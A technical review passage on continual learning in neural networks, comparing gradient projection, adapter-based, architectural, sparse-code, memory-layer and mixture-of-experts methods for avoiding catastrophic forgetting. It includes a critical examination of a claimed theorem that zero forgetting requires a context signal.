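Projection makes the first term on the right zero if x is protected. It does not remove the second term, which carries forward errors from the layers below. The new input x′ may also point partly outside the stored directions, which leaves it less protected in later training. Wu raises the same objection to AlphaEdit, which edits facts in language models by projecting updates away from inputs it needs to preserve. AlphaEdit's protection holds for fixed inputs, but the inputs drift under continual training.

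### Task boundaries and labels

GPM uses the ordinary loss and keeps no examples, so it meets the first two conditions on the checklist. It fails the fourth because someone has to mark the end of each task so that the program can compute the new directions. OGD has the same requirement.

Projection itself doesn't require knowing which task an input belongs to. *Task-Agnostic Federated Continual Learning via Replay-Free Gradient Projection* (2025) uses this in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. But most of GPM's published results come from experiments that provided task labels. Permuted MNIST was the only benchmark where all tasks shared one output layer and no label was given at test time. On the others, Saha and colleagues gave each task its own output layer, which they left unprotected because later tasks never updated it.

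GPM does worse when the network has to choose among all the classes it has seen. In an experiment where the network learned the ten digits one at a time, GPM ended at 70.67% accuracy with a BWT of −26 points. Published scores for the same test were 10% for EWC, which is no better than guessing, and 81.80% for a method that replays imitations of old data. Saha and colleagues concluded that some form of replay is inevitable in this setting.

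### Relaxing the rule to let old tasks improve

Strict projection blocks helpful changes along with harmful ones. Suppose training on task A had stopped early, at weights (0.4, 0.4), so that the model predicted 0.8 instead of 1. If the next task had the same input and target, its gradient would lie entirely along the protected direction. GPM would remove all of it, and the model would not improve on either task. GEM would allow the step, because the two tasks' gradients point in the same direction.

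*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) loosens the rule by measuring how important each stored direction is to the old tasks and allowing scaled-down steps along it. CUBER, from *Beyond Not-Forgetting* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2022), tries to identify cases where a change would help. When a task ends, CUBER stores each layer's input directions, as GPM does, and the gradient of the task's loss at that point. Before a new task, it compares the new gradient g_t with each old task j in two ways, layer by layer.

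One test is whether a large share of g_t, at least half its length in their experiments, lies within the old task's input directions. The other is whether the new gradient agrees with the stored one:

$$g_j\cdot g_t \;\ge\; \varepsilon_2\,\lVert g_j\rVert\,\lVert g_t\rVert$$

Lin and colleagues set ε₂ to 0 in their main experiments, so any two gradients that did not conflict counted as agreeing. CUBER allows the weights to change within the old task's directions if both tests succeed, and otherwise projects the update as usual. It keeps checking whether the gradients agree during training and returns to projection when they start to conflict. Lin and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough, the old task's loss ends no higher than it began.

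The resulting BWT was positive but tiny, at +0.13 points on Split CIFAR-100 and +0.23 on Split miniImageNet, a sequence of 20 tasks with five classes of photographs each. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.08 and 0.15. GPM's BWT was −0.9 on Split CIFAR-100 and −0.7 on Split miniImageNet. CUBER's accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 was 75.54%, about three points higher than GPM's. By the identity given earlier, roughly two of those points came from learning the new tasks better and one from the difference in BWT. Lin and colleagues explain that a looser rule also gives new tasks more room.

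The agreement test relies on the direction of a stored gradient, which may be mostly noise because a well-trained network's loss gradient is close to zero. In an experiment with overlapping classes, CUBER usually selected the related old task, but for one new task it chose an old one with no classes in common. CUBER also adds a penalty term that limits movement within the old directions, so it no longer meets the checklist's first condition. Like GPM, it assumes clear task boundaries.

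### EWC and GPM compared

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared both methods on five benchmarks in *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer*. GPM averaged 75.02% accuracy with a BWT of −3 points, while a set of separate models averaged 80.06%. Their table lists EWC's average as 64.18%, with a BWT of −5 points. But the five EWC accuracies in the same table average 67.78%, so GPM's lead is about 7 points rather than 11.

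Much of this table also seems to repeat older results. Four of GPM's five accuracies and three of EWC's match those of Saha and colleagues to two decimal places. On three benchmarks, the score for separate models is the same as the one Saha and colleagues gave for a single network trained jointly on all tasks. The 2026 comparison therefore does not independently confirm the 2021 one, which is shown here with BWT in brackets.

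| Benchmark | EWC | GPM | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 89.97% (−4 points) | 93.91% (−3 points) | 96.70% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 68.80% (−2 points) | 72.48% (0 points) | 79.58% |
| Split miniImageNet | 52.01% (−12 points) | 60.41% (0 points) | 69.46% |
| Five data sets | 88.64% (−4 points) | 91.22% (−1 point) | 91.54% |

GPM beats EWC on all four benchmarks, but for different reasons. On Split miniImageNet, EWC's learning accuracy works out at about 63%, against 60% for GPM, so EWC seems to have learned each task slightly better and then forgotten much more. On Permuted MNIST, about three points of GPM's four-point lead come from better learning, which suggests that EWC's penalty was too strong.

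Tuning could account for some of the difference between EWC and GPM. On Permuted MNIST without labels at test time, van de Ven and Tolias brought EWC within 3.3 points of joint training, while GPM was 2.8 points below joint training in the 2021 comparison, so a well-tuned EWC may be nearly as good as GPM on this benchmark. GPM's advantage on Split miniImageNet is larger and harder to attribute to tuning, though that result comes from a single research group testing its own method.

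Wang and colleagues describe their setting as task-incremental, with the task identifier available in both training and testing. Each task had its own output layer on all five benchmarks except, again, Permuted MNIST, so neither method's average on the other four is evidence about learning without task identifiers.

They also tested sequences of similar tasks, such as characters written by different people and photographs of different celebrities, smiling or not. GPM averaged 78.94% on these, more than separate networks (73.26%) or CUBER (76.05%). Its average BWT was +0.67 points, compared with +0.22 for CUBER, despite CUBER's more elaborate tests. GPM has no mechanism for improving old tasks, so its gain probably comes from gaps in its protection, which let related tasks improve one another.

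### Projection in language-model adapters

Most recent work applies projection to LoRA adapters, which add BAx to a layer's output. If every row of A is orthogonal to an old input x, then Ax is zero and the adapter has no effect on that input, whatever B contains. According to *Brainstacks* (2026), InfLoRA and NESS come close to this by restricting new updates to directions in which old inputs have almost no component. *Brainstacks* uses a similar projection to train a new set of adapters for each domain.

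O-LoRA keeps each new adapter orthogonal to the subspaces that earlier adapters used. This protection is weaker, because an old input can have components in both the old adapter's directions and the new one's. Wu notes that such methods use the geometry of weights or gradients as a proxy for forgetting, instead of the effect on the model's output, which is what matters. O-LoRA and InfLoRA are now standard baselines. *Latent-LoRA* (2026), for example, compares its method with both, and with EWC, on sequences of up to 15 language tasks. O-LoRA and InfLoRA impose orthogonality during training, whereas Ganguli claims that TFGN's architecture produces it without any projection.

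*Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) relates forgetting to the angle between successive tasks' gradient subspaces. It finds that the adapter's rank affects forgetting only when those subspaces are similar, so a smaller adapter does not necessarily forget less.

Rounding error alone makes projection imperfect in adapters too. *PaLoRA* (2026) models the part of an update that leaks into old directions. In its model, forgetting is proportional to the square of the update's scale, while progress is proportional to the scale itself, so halving a step cuts its damage to a quarter and its progress to a half. But making up the lost progress takes more steps, and each of them can leak too.

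Other projects have returned to using stored examples. In *GEM-Style Constraints for PEFT with Dual Gradient Projection in LoRA*, Tekmen, Yin and Tong (2026) applied GEM's test to the adapter's weights alone, using an approximate calculation. They trained GPT-2, a 355-million-parameter language model, on three news-classification tasks. Accuracy was within about 0.04 points of GEM's and about 1.4 points above A-GEM's, and the projection ran roughly a thousand times faster than GEM's.

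*Low-Rank Adapters Initialization via Gradient Surgery for Continual Learning* (Pasquali, Barros and colleagues, 2026) uses projection only to choose an adapter's starting weights. The method combines gradients from the new task and a replay buffer, removes the conflict between them, and builds the initial adapter from the result. It led to less forgetting than ordinary LoRA and two other ways of initialising an adapter. Both methods need old examples, so they fail the checklist's second condition.

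## Why do many architectural methods need a task identifier, and is it avoidable?

The best-known architectural methods reserve some weights for each task, whereas elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and gradient projection keep every task in the same weights and restrict how those weights may change. Later training can't overwrite the reserved weights, but the model has to use the right ones for each input, and most of these methods use a task identifier to select them.

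### A new column for each task

The most literal version is the progressive network, which Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues described in *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016). It begins as an ordinary network, or column, that learns the first task. When the second task arrives, the researchers freeze that column and add another with new random weights. Each layer of the new column takes input from the layer below it and, through lateral connections, from the same level of every older column. For layer i of column k,

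$$h_{k,i} = f\Big(W_{k,i}\,h_{k,i-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} U_{k,j,i}\,h_{j,i-1}\Big)$$

where h stands for a layer's outputs, W for the column's own weights, U for the lateral weights and f for the non-linear function. At test time, the task label determines which column's output to use.

Forgetting is zero by construction because no connection leads from a newer column to an older one. The output for task 1 depends only on the input and the first column, which never changes. For the same reason, the first column can't benefit from later tasks.

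Rusu and colleagues measured transfer from old tasks to new ones in video games. On altered versions of Pong, a two-column network's average score during training was 209% of a separate network's. Fine-tuning an old network reached 181%, and a column attached to a frozen random one reached 134%, so part of the gain came from extra size alone. On randomly chosen Atari games, the two-column network (132%) did no better than fine-tuning (133%), but it kept its old skill. All these figures average the best three of 25 runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance.

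The drawback is that the network grows with each task. Ten tasks need ten columns and 45 sets of lateral connections at each level. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) points out that the number of lateral weights grows with the square of the number of tasks, and replaces each lateral matrix with the product of two thin ones, as LoRA does. Each set of connections then needs far fewer weights, but the number of sets still grows at the same rate.

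### Masks on a network of fixed size

*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) avoids adding columns by reusing the many weights that a trained network can lose with little harm. After each task, it sets the smallest 50% or 75% of that task's weights to zero, briefly retrains the rest and freezes them. It then trains the zeroed weights on the next task, which can also use the frozen ones. A mask records which weights each task uses, and the task label selects the mask at test time.

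They started with a network trained on ImageNet and added three tasks: recognising birds, cars and flowers. With 75% pruning, the error rates on the new tasks were 24.95%, 15.75% and 9.75%, which were 1.1 to 2.4 points higher than with separate networks. The combined model was 595 megabytes, compared with 2,173 for four separate networks. The error on ImageNet rose from 28.42% to 30.87%, but all of the increase came from the initial pruning, before any new task was added. The ImageNet error could not change after that, because the method also freezes the biases and normalisation statistics that all the tasks share.

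The supply of free weights shrinks quickly. If each task takes a quarter of the weights that are still free, 42% of the network's weights are free after three tasks and under 6% after ten.

Hard attention to the task (HAT) masks whole units and learns each mask along with the task. Serrà, Surís and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task* (2018). For each task, every unit has a trainable number e, and the network multiplies the unit's output by

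$$a = \sigma(s\,e)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. The scale s is large at test time, so a is almost exactly 0 or 1. During later tasks, HAT multiplies the gradient of the weight from unit j to unit i by

$$1 - \min(a_i, a_j)$$

where a_i and a_j are now the highest values that any earlier task gave those units. A weight matters to an old task only if that task uses the units at both ends. If the mask switches off unit j, nothing passes along the weight, and if it switches off unit i, whatever arrives there has no effect. The rule therefore freezes every weight that an old task needs. It also freezes some that none of them needs, such as a weight between a unit used only by task 1 and a unit used only by task 2.

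Serrà and colleagues trained networks of equal total size on eight image data sets in random order. Their "forgetting ratio" is 0 when a network does as well as with joint training and −1 when it does no better than guessing. HAT scored −0.06, progressive networks −0.11, EWC −0.25 and plain sequential training −0.66. Progressive networks cannot forget, so their −0.11 must come from weaker learning rather than forgetting, as the fixed total size left each task only a narrow column.

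HAT also adds a term to the loss that discourages a task from claiming new units. This saves room for later tasks, but HAT therefore fails the checklist's first condition, which requires training with the ordinary loss. A long sequence of tasks can still exhaust the network's capacity, and *AdaHAT* (2026) reports that methods with hard masks get drastically worse once this happens. Its method does better on such sequences by allowing small updates to the weights that old tasks use, which gives up the guarantee.

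Masks without freezing offer no such guarantee. Van de Ven and Tolias tested a method that switches off a different random set of units for each task and leaves all the weights trainable. It scored 99.10% on Split MNIST but 91.40% on Permuted MNIST, below EWC's 94.74%. The random sets overlap, so tasks can still overwrite the weights they share. They tested the method only in the task-incremental setting, because the network cannot select the mask without a task label.

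### Weights generated from a task code

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. In *Continual learning with hypernetworks*, von Oswald, Henning and colleagues (2019) gave each task a short vector e_t, which the hypernetwork turns into a complete set of weights for that task. Training adjusts both the vector and the hypernetwork's parameters Θ. At test time, the task identifier determines which vector to use.

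All tasks share Θ, so learning a new task could change the weights that the hypernetwork generates for old codes. To prevent this, the method keeps a copy Θ* from before the new task and adds a penalty, which in simplified form is

$$\frac{\beta}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big\lVert f_h(e_t,\Theta^*) - f_h(e_t,\Theta)\big\rVert^2$$

Here f_h is the hypernetwork, T is the number of the current task and β sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs the old codes but no old images. The hypernetwork can be slightly smaller than the network it generates. For Split MNIST, 465,672 parameters produced 478,410 weights.

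The hypernetwork's architecture does not guarantee zero forgetting, so it needs a penalty term as well as a task label. On a sequence of CIFAR tasks, accuracy on old tasks barely changed with the penalty, but the same hypernetwork forgot heavily without it. The penalty also holds the weights for old tasks in place, so later training has little chance of improving performance on those tasks, and von Oswald and colleagues expect only weak backward transfer. *Exploiting Task Relationships in Continual Learning via Transferability-Aware Task Embeddings* (2025) keeps both the task codes and the penalty, and adds another loss term that gives the hypernetwork information about how closely the tasks are related.

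Progressive networks, PackNet, HAT and hypernetworks all need a signal when one task ends and the next begins, so they fail the checklist's fourth condition as well as the third.

### Inferring the task from the input

Sometimes a task identifier is unavoidable. Serrà and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to distinguish birds from dogs, then brown animals from black ones, using the same pictures. For a picture of a brown dog, the right answer is "dog" in the first task and "brown" in the second, and the network can't determine from the picture which task applies.

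In many benchmarks, however, each class belongs to only one task, so the image does contain the missing information. The probability of a class then splits into two factors:

$$p(\text{class} \mid \text{image}) = p(\text{task} \mid \text{image}) \times p(\text{class} \mid \text{image}, \text{task})$$

Reserved weights protect the second factor. The first needs a component of its own.

The simplest way to infer the task in the hypernetwork experiments needs no extra training. It runs the image through the network with each task's weights and chooses the task whose output has the lowest entropy, meaning the most confident one. On Permuted MNIST, accuracy was 97.57% with the task label and 91.75% when the network had to infer the task as well as the digit. On Split MNIST, it fell from 99.79% to 69.48%. The weights for each pair of digits still classified that pair almost perfectly, so nearly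 all the new errors came from choosing the wrong pair. Such errors can occur because a network trained only to separate 0 from 1 has not been trained to give an uncertain output for a 7.

A trained classifier can choose the task instead, but it has to learn the tasks in sequence too. If it sees only the current task's images, the correct answer is always "the current task", so nothing trains it to give any other. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that their task classifier is prone to catastrophic forgetting. They protected it by training it on generated imitations of old images, and protected the generator with a second hypernetwork that had its own penalty. In the domain-incremental version of Split MNIST, this raised accuracy from 87.01% with the entropy rule to 94.43%. But the method avoids needing the label only by using imitations of old data, which the checklist's second condition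 rules out.

*A Multi-Head Model for Continual Learning via Out-of-Distribution Replay* (2022) combines HAT's masks with training that teaches each task's model to recognise inputs from outside its task. This directly addresses the misplaced confidence, but it again uses replay.

Gradient descent cannot overwrite a selector that has no trainable weights. In *Rehearsal-free Continual Language Learning via Efficient Parameter Isolation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) give each language task a small set of private parameters alongside a shared pre-trained model, and use a non-parametric method to select the set at test time. They store no old data and report results comparable to, or better than, those of methods that do. This is good evidence that a model can sometimes work without a task label at test time. The selector still depends on the features it receives, so it could fail if later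 training changed them or if two tasks had similar inputs.

### The claim that zero forgetting requires a context signal

Cheng (2026), in *Context Channel Capacity*, makes a much stronger claim: no model can avoid forgetting unless a signal that identifies the task determines its weights. Cheng calls any such input a context signal, c. It could be a label or something computed from the data. If the model uses weights θ(c), its context capacity is

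$$C = \max_{p(c)} I(c;\theta(c))$$

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that the weights reveal about the signal. A model that uses the same weights for every input has C = 0. Identifying one of K equally likely tasks takes H = log₂K bits, or 2.32 bits for five tasks. The central theorem is

$$\text{forgetting} \;\ge\; \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{C}{H}\right)\times \text{maximum forgetting}$$

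The maximum is how much a model forgets when it retains only its latest task. According to a corollary, any model with C = 0 must forget at least this much, whatever its learning algorithm.

Cheng tested eight methods on Split MNIST, with one output layer for all ten digits. Cheng estimated context capacity by giving the model another task's signal and measuring the drop in accuracy as a fraction. Forgetting is the average drop, in points, from the best earlier score.

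| Method | Estimated context capacity | Accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 0 | 18.7% | 97.1 |
| EWC | 0 | 18.9% | 97.6 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 0 | 16.4% | 97.1 |
| Learning without forgetting | 0 | 24.2% | 54.8 |
| Replay | 0 | 85.9% | 12.5 |
| CFlow | 0 | 92.4% | 6.1 |
| Hypernetwork, given the label | 0.976 | 98.8% | 0.0 |
| Hypernetwork, given batch statistics | 0.952 | 98.9% | 0.0 |

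Learning without forgetting trains the network to preserve its old outputs on the new task's images. CFlow computes its weights from a learned starting point and a context signal, but it was just as accurate with the wrong signal as with the right one. This wrong-context test is useful in itself because it shows whether a model uses the signal it is given.

In the table, the estimate separates methods with zero forgetting from those with some, but the results don't support Cheng's claim that it "perfectly predicts" forgetting. Under the corollary, every method with zero capacity must forget the maximum, which Cheng puts at about 97 points, yet the six such methods forget between 6.1 and 97.6 points. Replay and CFlow are strong counterexamples because they learned the tasks well and kept most of what they learned. Learning without forgetting is a weak one, since its scores imply an average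 accuracy of at most 68% just after learning each task, so it had less to lose.

Cheng reports an even clearer exception, a network with sparse activity and no context signal that reached 73.19% accuracy. Its forgetting was −0.42 points, meaning that its accuracy on old tasks improved slightly. At each task boundary, it used old tasks' data to update the templates by which it recognises digits. Replay and CFlow also reused old data. Restricting the corollary to methods that never return to old data would make it consistent with these three cases, but the theorem contains no such restriction, and the restriction would also exclude Cheng's hypernetworks.

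### Where the proof fails

The proof treats the weights as a message from which someone tries to guess the task. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a minimum for the probability of a wrong guess:

$$P_{\text{error}} \ge \frac{H - C - 1}{\log_2(K-1)}$$

Cheng then assumes that forgetting is at least this probability times the maximum. To reach the final theorem, Cheng replaces log₂(K − 1) with the slightly larger H and drops the −1. The first change is valid because it lowers the bound. Dropping the −1 raises the lower bound, which needs a further argument. Cheng writes in the main text that this step "tightens the bound", and in the appendix that the term is negligible when there are many tasks.

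With five tasks, the −1 in Fano's inequality isn't negligible. For C = 0, the inequality gives a minimum error rate of 66% for guessing the task, and dropping the −1 raises that minimum to 100%. The 100% figure is false, because picking one of the five tasks at random is wrong only 80% of the time.

The theorem would still be false with the −1 restored, because the bound would require about 64 points of forgetting from every method with zero context capacity, and replay forgot 12.5. The more basic error is in the step from guessing to forgetting, where the proof assumes that weights that don't identify the current task must be wrong for it. The same weights may be right for all the tasks at once, in which case no task needs to be identified.

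A model with three weights can learn three tasks in turn without forgetting any, even though it has no context signal (C = 0) and the theorem therefore predicts maximum forgetting. Suppose the model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and its weights start at zero. The tasks have inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and each has a target of 1. Ordinary gradient descent sets w₁ to 1, then w₂, then w₃. Each task changes only its own weight, so the final weights (1, 1, 1) solve all three.

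### One fixed function for all the tasks

The proof accounts for information about the task only from the context signal and the weights. But a network's prediction also depends on its input, which can carry the same information. An image of a 7 is enough to identify the digit, so a single function from images to digits can solve all five tasks of Split MNIST. Van de Ven and Tolias trained such a network on all the data together, and it reached 97.94% accuracy without a task label, using the same weights for every image.

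A task identifier is unavoidable in principle only when the same input needs different answers in different tasks. Otherwise, a single function can in principle give the right answer for every input. Whether sequential training can find that function without old data is a separate question that depends on the learning method as well as the architecture. The next section covers networks that route inputs through different units without a task label, which rely on training being able to find such a function.

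Cheng's experiments do not test that question fairly, because the hypernetworks did not learn the tasks in sequence. Cheng states in a footnote to a table comparing the methods that the hypernetworks' shared parameters were fixed after joint training, and writes elsewhere that this training avoids sequential forgetting "by construction". The published results matrix confirms this. In the row for the first task, the network already scores 97.2% on the fifth, though it should not yet have seen the other four. All five rows are identical, and forgetting was therefore zero, because nothing changed between the measurements.

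The hypernetwork's 80-point lead over EWC therefore reflects two advantages, joint training and a task label. In van de Ven and Tolias's experiments, EWC reached 98.64% with the label, almost the same as the hypernetwork's 98.8%, and an ordinary network reached 97.94% with joint training. They used more training images than Cheng, so small differences mean little, but either advantage alone seems enough to close most of the gap.

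The second hypernetwork received no task label, but it computed its signal from the average and variance of a batch of images that all came from the same task. This works when the tasks look different. On CIFAR-10, where the batch statistics of different tasks were almost identical, accuracy fell to 54.4%, compared with 77.7% with the task label. Cheng raised it to 77.0% by using gradients computed from correctly labelled examples at test time. In this benchmark, each class belongs to only one task, so a correct class label also identifies the task.

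The 2019 experiments showed that hypernetworks can also learn in sequence, and the results count against Cheng's slogan that "architecture determines destiny". The hypernetwork had the same structure and task codes with and without the penalty, but it forgot heavily only without the penalty. A context signal may make forgetting easier to avoid, but the learning algorithm still matters.

### The limit set by finite capacity

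One part of the theory is sound. Suppose a network has d weights and each can store b bits. If the tasks are unrelated and each needs at least R bits for the network to do better than chance, then the number of tasks it can retain satisfies

$$K \le \frac{b\,d}{R}$$

Beyond that number of tasks, the network must forget at least one. Cheng describes zero forgetting, sequential learning and a fixed number of weights as an impossible combination, but they are incompatible only for an unlimited series of unrelated tasks. The argument does not rule out zero forgetting below the limit. Related tasks can also share stored information, so a network may retain many more of them.

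Cheng also proves that information about the first data set can't increase as the weights pass through later tasks, if the tasks are independent and the old data do not return. This is correct, but the information can stay constant, as it does in a frozen column. The theorem therefore doesn't show that forgetting is inevitable, despite its title.

The capacity limit also applies to hypernetworks. Cheng estimates that the context channel could distinguish about 8.5 × 10¹⁷ tasks, but distinguishing tasks is much easier than storing their solutions, which have to fit in the hypernetwork's own parameters. The paper reports fewer than 100,000 parameters, but one matrix it describes, 4,842 by 64, alone has 309,888, more than the whole network used for EWC.

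Cheng attributes EWC's failure on Split MNIST to exhausted capacity. The network had about 235,000 weights, or 7.5 million bits at 32 bits each, though the usable capacity is much smaller. The same network reached 85.9% with replay, so it had enough capacity for most of what EWC lost. Replay and joint training have the same capacity limit as sequential training, so the limit cannot explain why sequential training does so much worse on these five tasks.

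## How can a network's structure keep tasks apart without labels?

A network that receives no task identifier can still use different weights for different inputs, provided that the input itself determines which ones. If two inputs use separate weights, training on one can't change the output for the other, and the loss needs no extra term. For a single layer, where the gradient for one example is δxᵀ, the gradients for an example from task A and one from task B have the inner product

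$$g_A\cdot g_B = (\delta_A\cdot\delta_B)\,(x_A\cdot x_B)$$

This is zero if the two examples share no active inputs, or if their error signals reach no units in common. Several kinds of structure make one or both factors small. CMP, covered in the next section, combines several of these structures. Ganguli claims that TFGN achieves a similar separation in large language models.

In the two-weight model from earlier, the input is (1, 1) for task A and (1, 0) for task B. Suppose a fixed first layer converts each input (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₁ − x₂). The inputs become (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. Training on A then changes only the first weight and training on B changes only the second, so training on one task can't damage what the model learned on the other.

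Learning one task also no longer helps with the other. If B's target were 1 instead of 0, the original model would start task B with a prediction of 0.5 because of what it learned from A, while the recoded model would start from 0. The protection depends on the first layer staying fixed, because any change to it could make the codes overlap again.

### Sparse codes

In a sparse code, only a few of a layer's units are active for any input. A simple way to produce one is to keep the k most active units in a layer of n and set the rest to zero. If two inputs have random codes, each active unit in the first has a k/n chance of being active in the second, so the codes share k²/n units on average. With 64 of 1,024 units active, two codes share an average of 4 units, about 6% of each code. In a dense layer with half of its 1,024 units active, they share an average of 256, or half of each code.

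Related inputs share more units than this, so training on one picture of a cat can help with the next. This overlap is also essential for keeping tasks apart, because each task has many examples. If all codes were random, 100 examples would activate 99.8% of the 1,024 units at least once. A sparse layer protects an old task only if the new task's inputs keep activating the same limited group of units. It offers the least protection when two tasks have similar inputs that need different answers.

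Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, tested SDMLP, a network of this kind with a single hidden layer. Its input is a list of 256 numbers that a frozen image network computes from a photograph. The ten most active hidden units stay on, and only their weights change. The paired units of 2013 worked similarly, but each competed with one neighbour instead of the whole layer.

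SDMLP learned CIFAR-10 two classes at a time and had to choose among all ten. With 10,000 hidden units, it reached 71% accuracy without a penalty, stored examples, task labels or task boundaries. An ordinary ReLU network of the same size reached 21%, about what it would score by recognising only the last two classes. Joint training on all ten classes reached 93%. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reached 65%, far better than in the class-incremental tests described earlier. Bricken and colleagues had tuned EWC carefully and rescaled the output scores to keep its gradients from vanishing.

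Adding EWC's penalty to SDMLP raised accuracy to 86%. The two methods complement each other because the sparse code limits which units change, and the penalty limits which of their weights do. FlyModel, an earlier sparse network based on the fruit fly's brain, reached 82% without a penalty. Its input weights are fixed, so training can't alter which units an input activates. (It also made only one pass over each task's data, while the other networks made 2,000.)

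Sparsity alone was not enough to prevent forgetting. Bricken and colleagues took a smaller SDMLP, which had 1,000 units and reached 63% accuracy, and removed its other features one at a time. Accuracy fell to 20% when they gave the hidden units a bias (a constant added to each unit's input) or let the overall length of the weights differ between units. In both cases, a few units won nearly every competition, so each new task overwrote them. A bias in the output layer was just as harmful because it favoured the newest classes whatever the input.

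The optimiser also affected accuracy, which was 23% with Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam uses running averages of past gradients, so it keeps changing a unit's weights after the unit has stopped being active. Some units also never win and so never learn, which leaves fewer units to divide among the tasks. SDMLP avoids this by starting pre-training with every unit active and gradually lowering k. Without that gradual change, accuracy was 35%.

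Bricken and colleagues had trained the hidden layer on ImageNet before the task sequence began. Dropping this step, or training directly on pixels, changed the accuracies but not the ranking of the methods. However, when they trained sparse layers together with the image network, many units stopped responding and the model failed to learn continually. They attribute this largely to the sparse layers' inputs changing during training. The experiments therefore support using sparse codes in one layer on top of stable features, but not yet in a deep network where every layer is learning.

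### Memory slots chosen by content

A memory layer applies the same principle to a much larger pool of weights. The layer contains many slots, each with a key and a value. It computes a query from its input, finds the keys that best match the query and outputs a weighted average of their values. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) used a language model with 1.3 billion parameters in which a pool of a million slots replaced one of the middle feed-forward layers. For each token, the memory layer reads the 32 best matches in each of four parallel lookups.

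Reading so few slots does not prevent forgetting on its own. Some slots help with general matters such as syntax, and if training changes every slot that a new fact activates, it changes those too. Sparse memory fine-tuning therefore updates only the slots that the new text uses unusually often. For each batch of text, slot i receives the score

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\;\log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

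where c(i) is the number of times the batch reads the slot, |B| is the number of background batches (1,000 batches of general text, processed in advance) and b(i) is the number of those that read it. Search engines use the same formula, called TF-IDF, to find the words that are characteristic of a document. A slot that all 1,000 background batches read has a score of zero, however often the new batch reads it. Training then changes only the values in the top-scoring slots. The keys, the other slots and the rest of the model stay frozen, so a given input always reads the same slots.

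Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, updating 500 slots per step. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a general question-answering benchmark, fell by 11%. The score fell by 71% with LoRA and by 89% with full fine-tuning, although neither method taught the model more of the new facts. In a second test, the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages. Sparse updates again matched the other methods on the new material and caused much less forgetting.

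The memory model used plain gradient descent in this comparison and the other two methods used a version of Adam, but this difference explains only part of the gap. With plain gradient descent, LoRA's best score on the new facts was 0.58 and full fine-tuning's was 0.65, while the memory model exceeded 0.7. At those settings, LoRA scored 0.09 on NaturalQuestions and full fine-tuning scored 0.01, compared with 0.14 at the lowest learning rates. Lin and colleagues also found less forgetting with sparse updates when all three methods used Adam.

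The memory model's structure protected old knowledge only when combined with sparse updates. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all the model's weights, its loss on school mathematics problems ended at 3.87, compared with less than 1.5 under sparse updates. Wu's lookup table, described earlier, had a similar weakness. Sparse memory fine-tuning blocks the gradient for most slots. This changes the update rule, as gradient projection does, so the method is only partly architectural.

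The background counts also protect only what the model knew at the start, because they come from text that represents that knowledge and don't change during training. Slots that hold newly learned facts gain no protection, so those facts last only if later ones select other slots. At 500 slots each, a thousand facts would fill half of the million-slot pool without any overlap, so a much longer series would have to reuse some slots. But a fact may need fewer than 500. In three examples that Lin and colleagues examined, updating 25 to 100 slots was enough for a correct answer.

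The model forgot significantly more when Lin and colleagues computed the background counts from the trivia questions instead of general text. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared TF-IDF with a score that measures how much more often a batch reads a slot than expected from the background text. TF-IDF preserved old knowledge better when the model learned from one set of questions, and the new score did better with another.

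Goyal and colleagues replaced three feed-forward layers of an existing model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, with memory layers. This damaged the model, so they had to retrain the new layers on general conversations before testing it. They measured forgetting from the repaired model, so their results exclude any lasting damage from the replacement. Updates to the lowest memory layer can also change the queries in the two above it, and therefore which slots the model reads for an old input.

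### Routing inputs to experts

A mixture of experts divides a layer into larger parts. It has several subnetworks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each input. In the version for language models that uses LoRA adapters as experts, the layer computes

$$h = W_0x + \sum_i \omega_i B_iA_i x, \qquad \omega = \mathrm{softmax}(W_G\,x)$$

W₀ is the frozen original matrix, and W_G contains the router's weights. The softmax turns the router's scores into positive shares that sum to 1. An expert with a small share contributes little to the output and receives a small gradient, so tasks that favour different experts interfere less.

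But the router is also a set of shared weights, and training on a new task can change it. In *SAME*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated this effect, called router drift, from damage to the experts. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images on eight tasks in turn and saved the router and experts after each one. When they fed the first task's test questions to later routers, each expert's share moved steadily further from its original value. They then froze each later set of experts and retrained only the router on the first task. Accuracy still did not return to its old level, so later training had damaged the experts too.

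Some of the apparent forgetting came from the format of the answers. The first task, a science quiz, required capital letters. After training on the second task, whose answers are mostly in lower case, 70.6% of the otherwise correct predictions were marked wrong because the model wrote "a" instead of "A". Accuracy recovered after the third task, where the labels are often capitalised. The model had forgotten less science than its score implied, although the format errors would still matter to a user who needs the right format.

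SAME stabilises the router by recording which directions its inputs have used and adjusting updates accordingly, much like gradient projection. This change alone raised average final accuracy on the eight tasks from 50.58% to 61.32%. Protecting the experts in a similar way raised it to 65.89%, and freezing some experts during each task raised it to 66.82%. But Xie and colleagues took competing methods' results on this benchmark from earlier publications, and the 50.58% in their step-by-step comparison exactly matches one of those published scores, so some of the first gain may come from differences in training. On a ten-task benchmark where they ran every method themselves, SAME beat the unprotected mixture of experts by 2.08 points, 46.53% to 44.45%.

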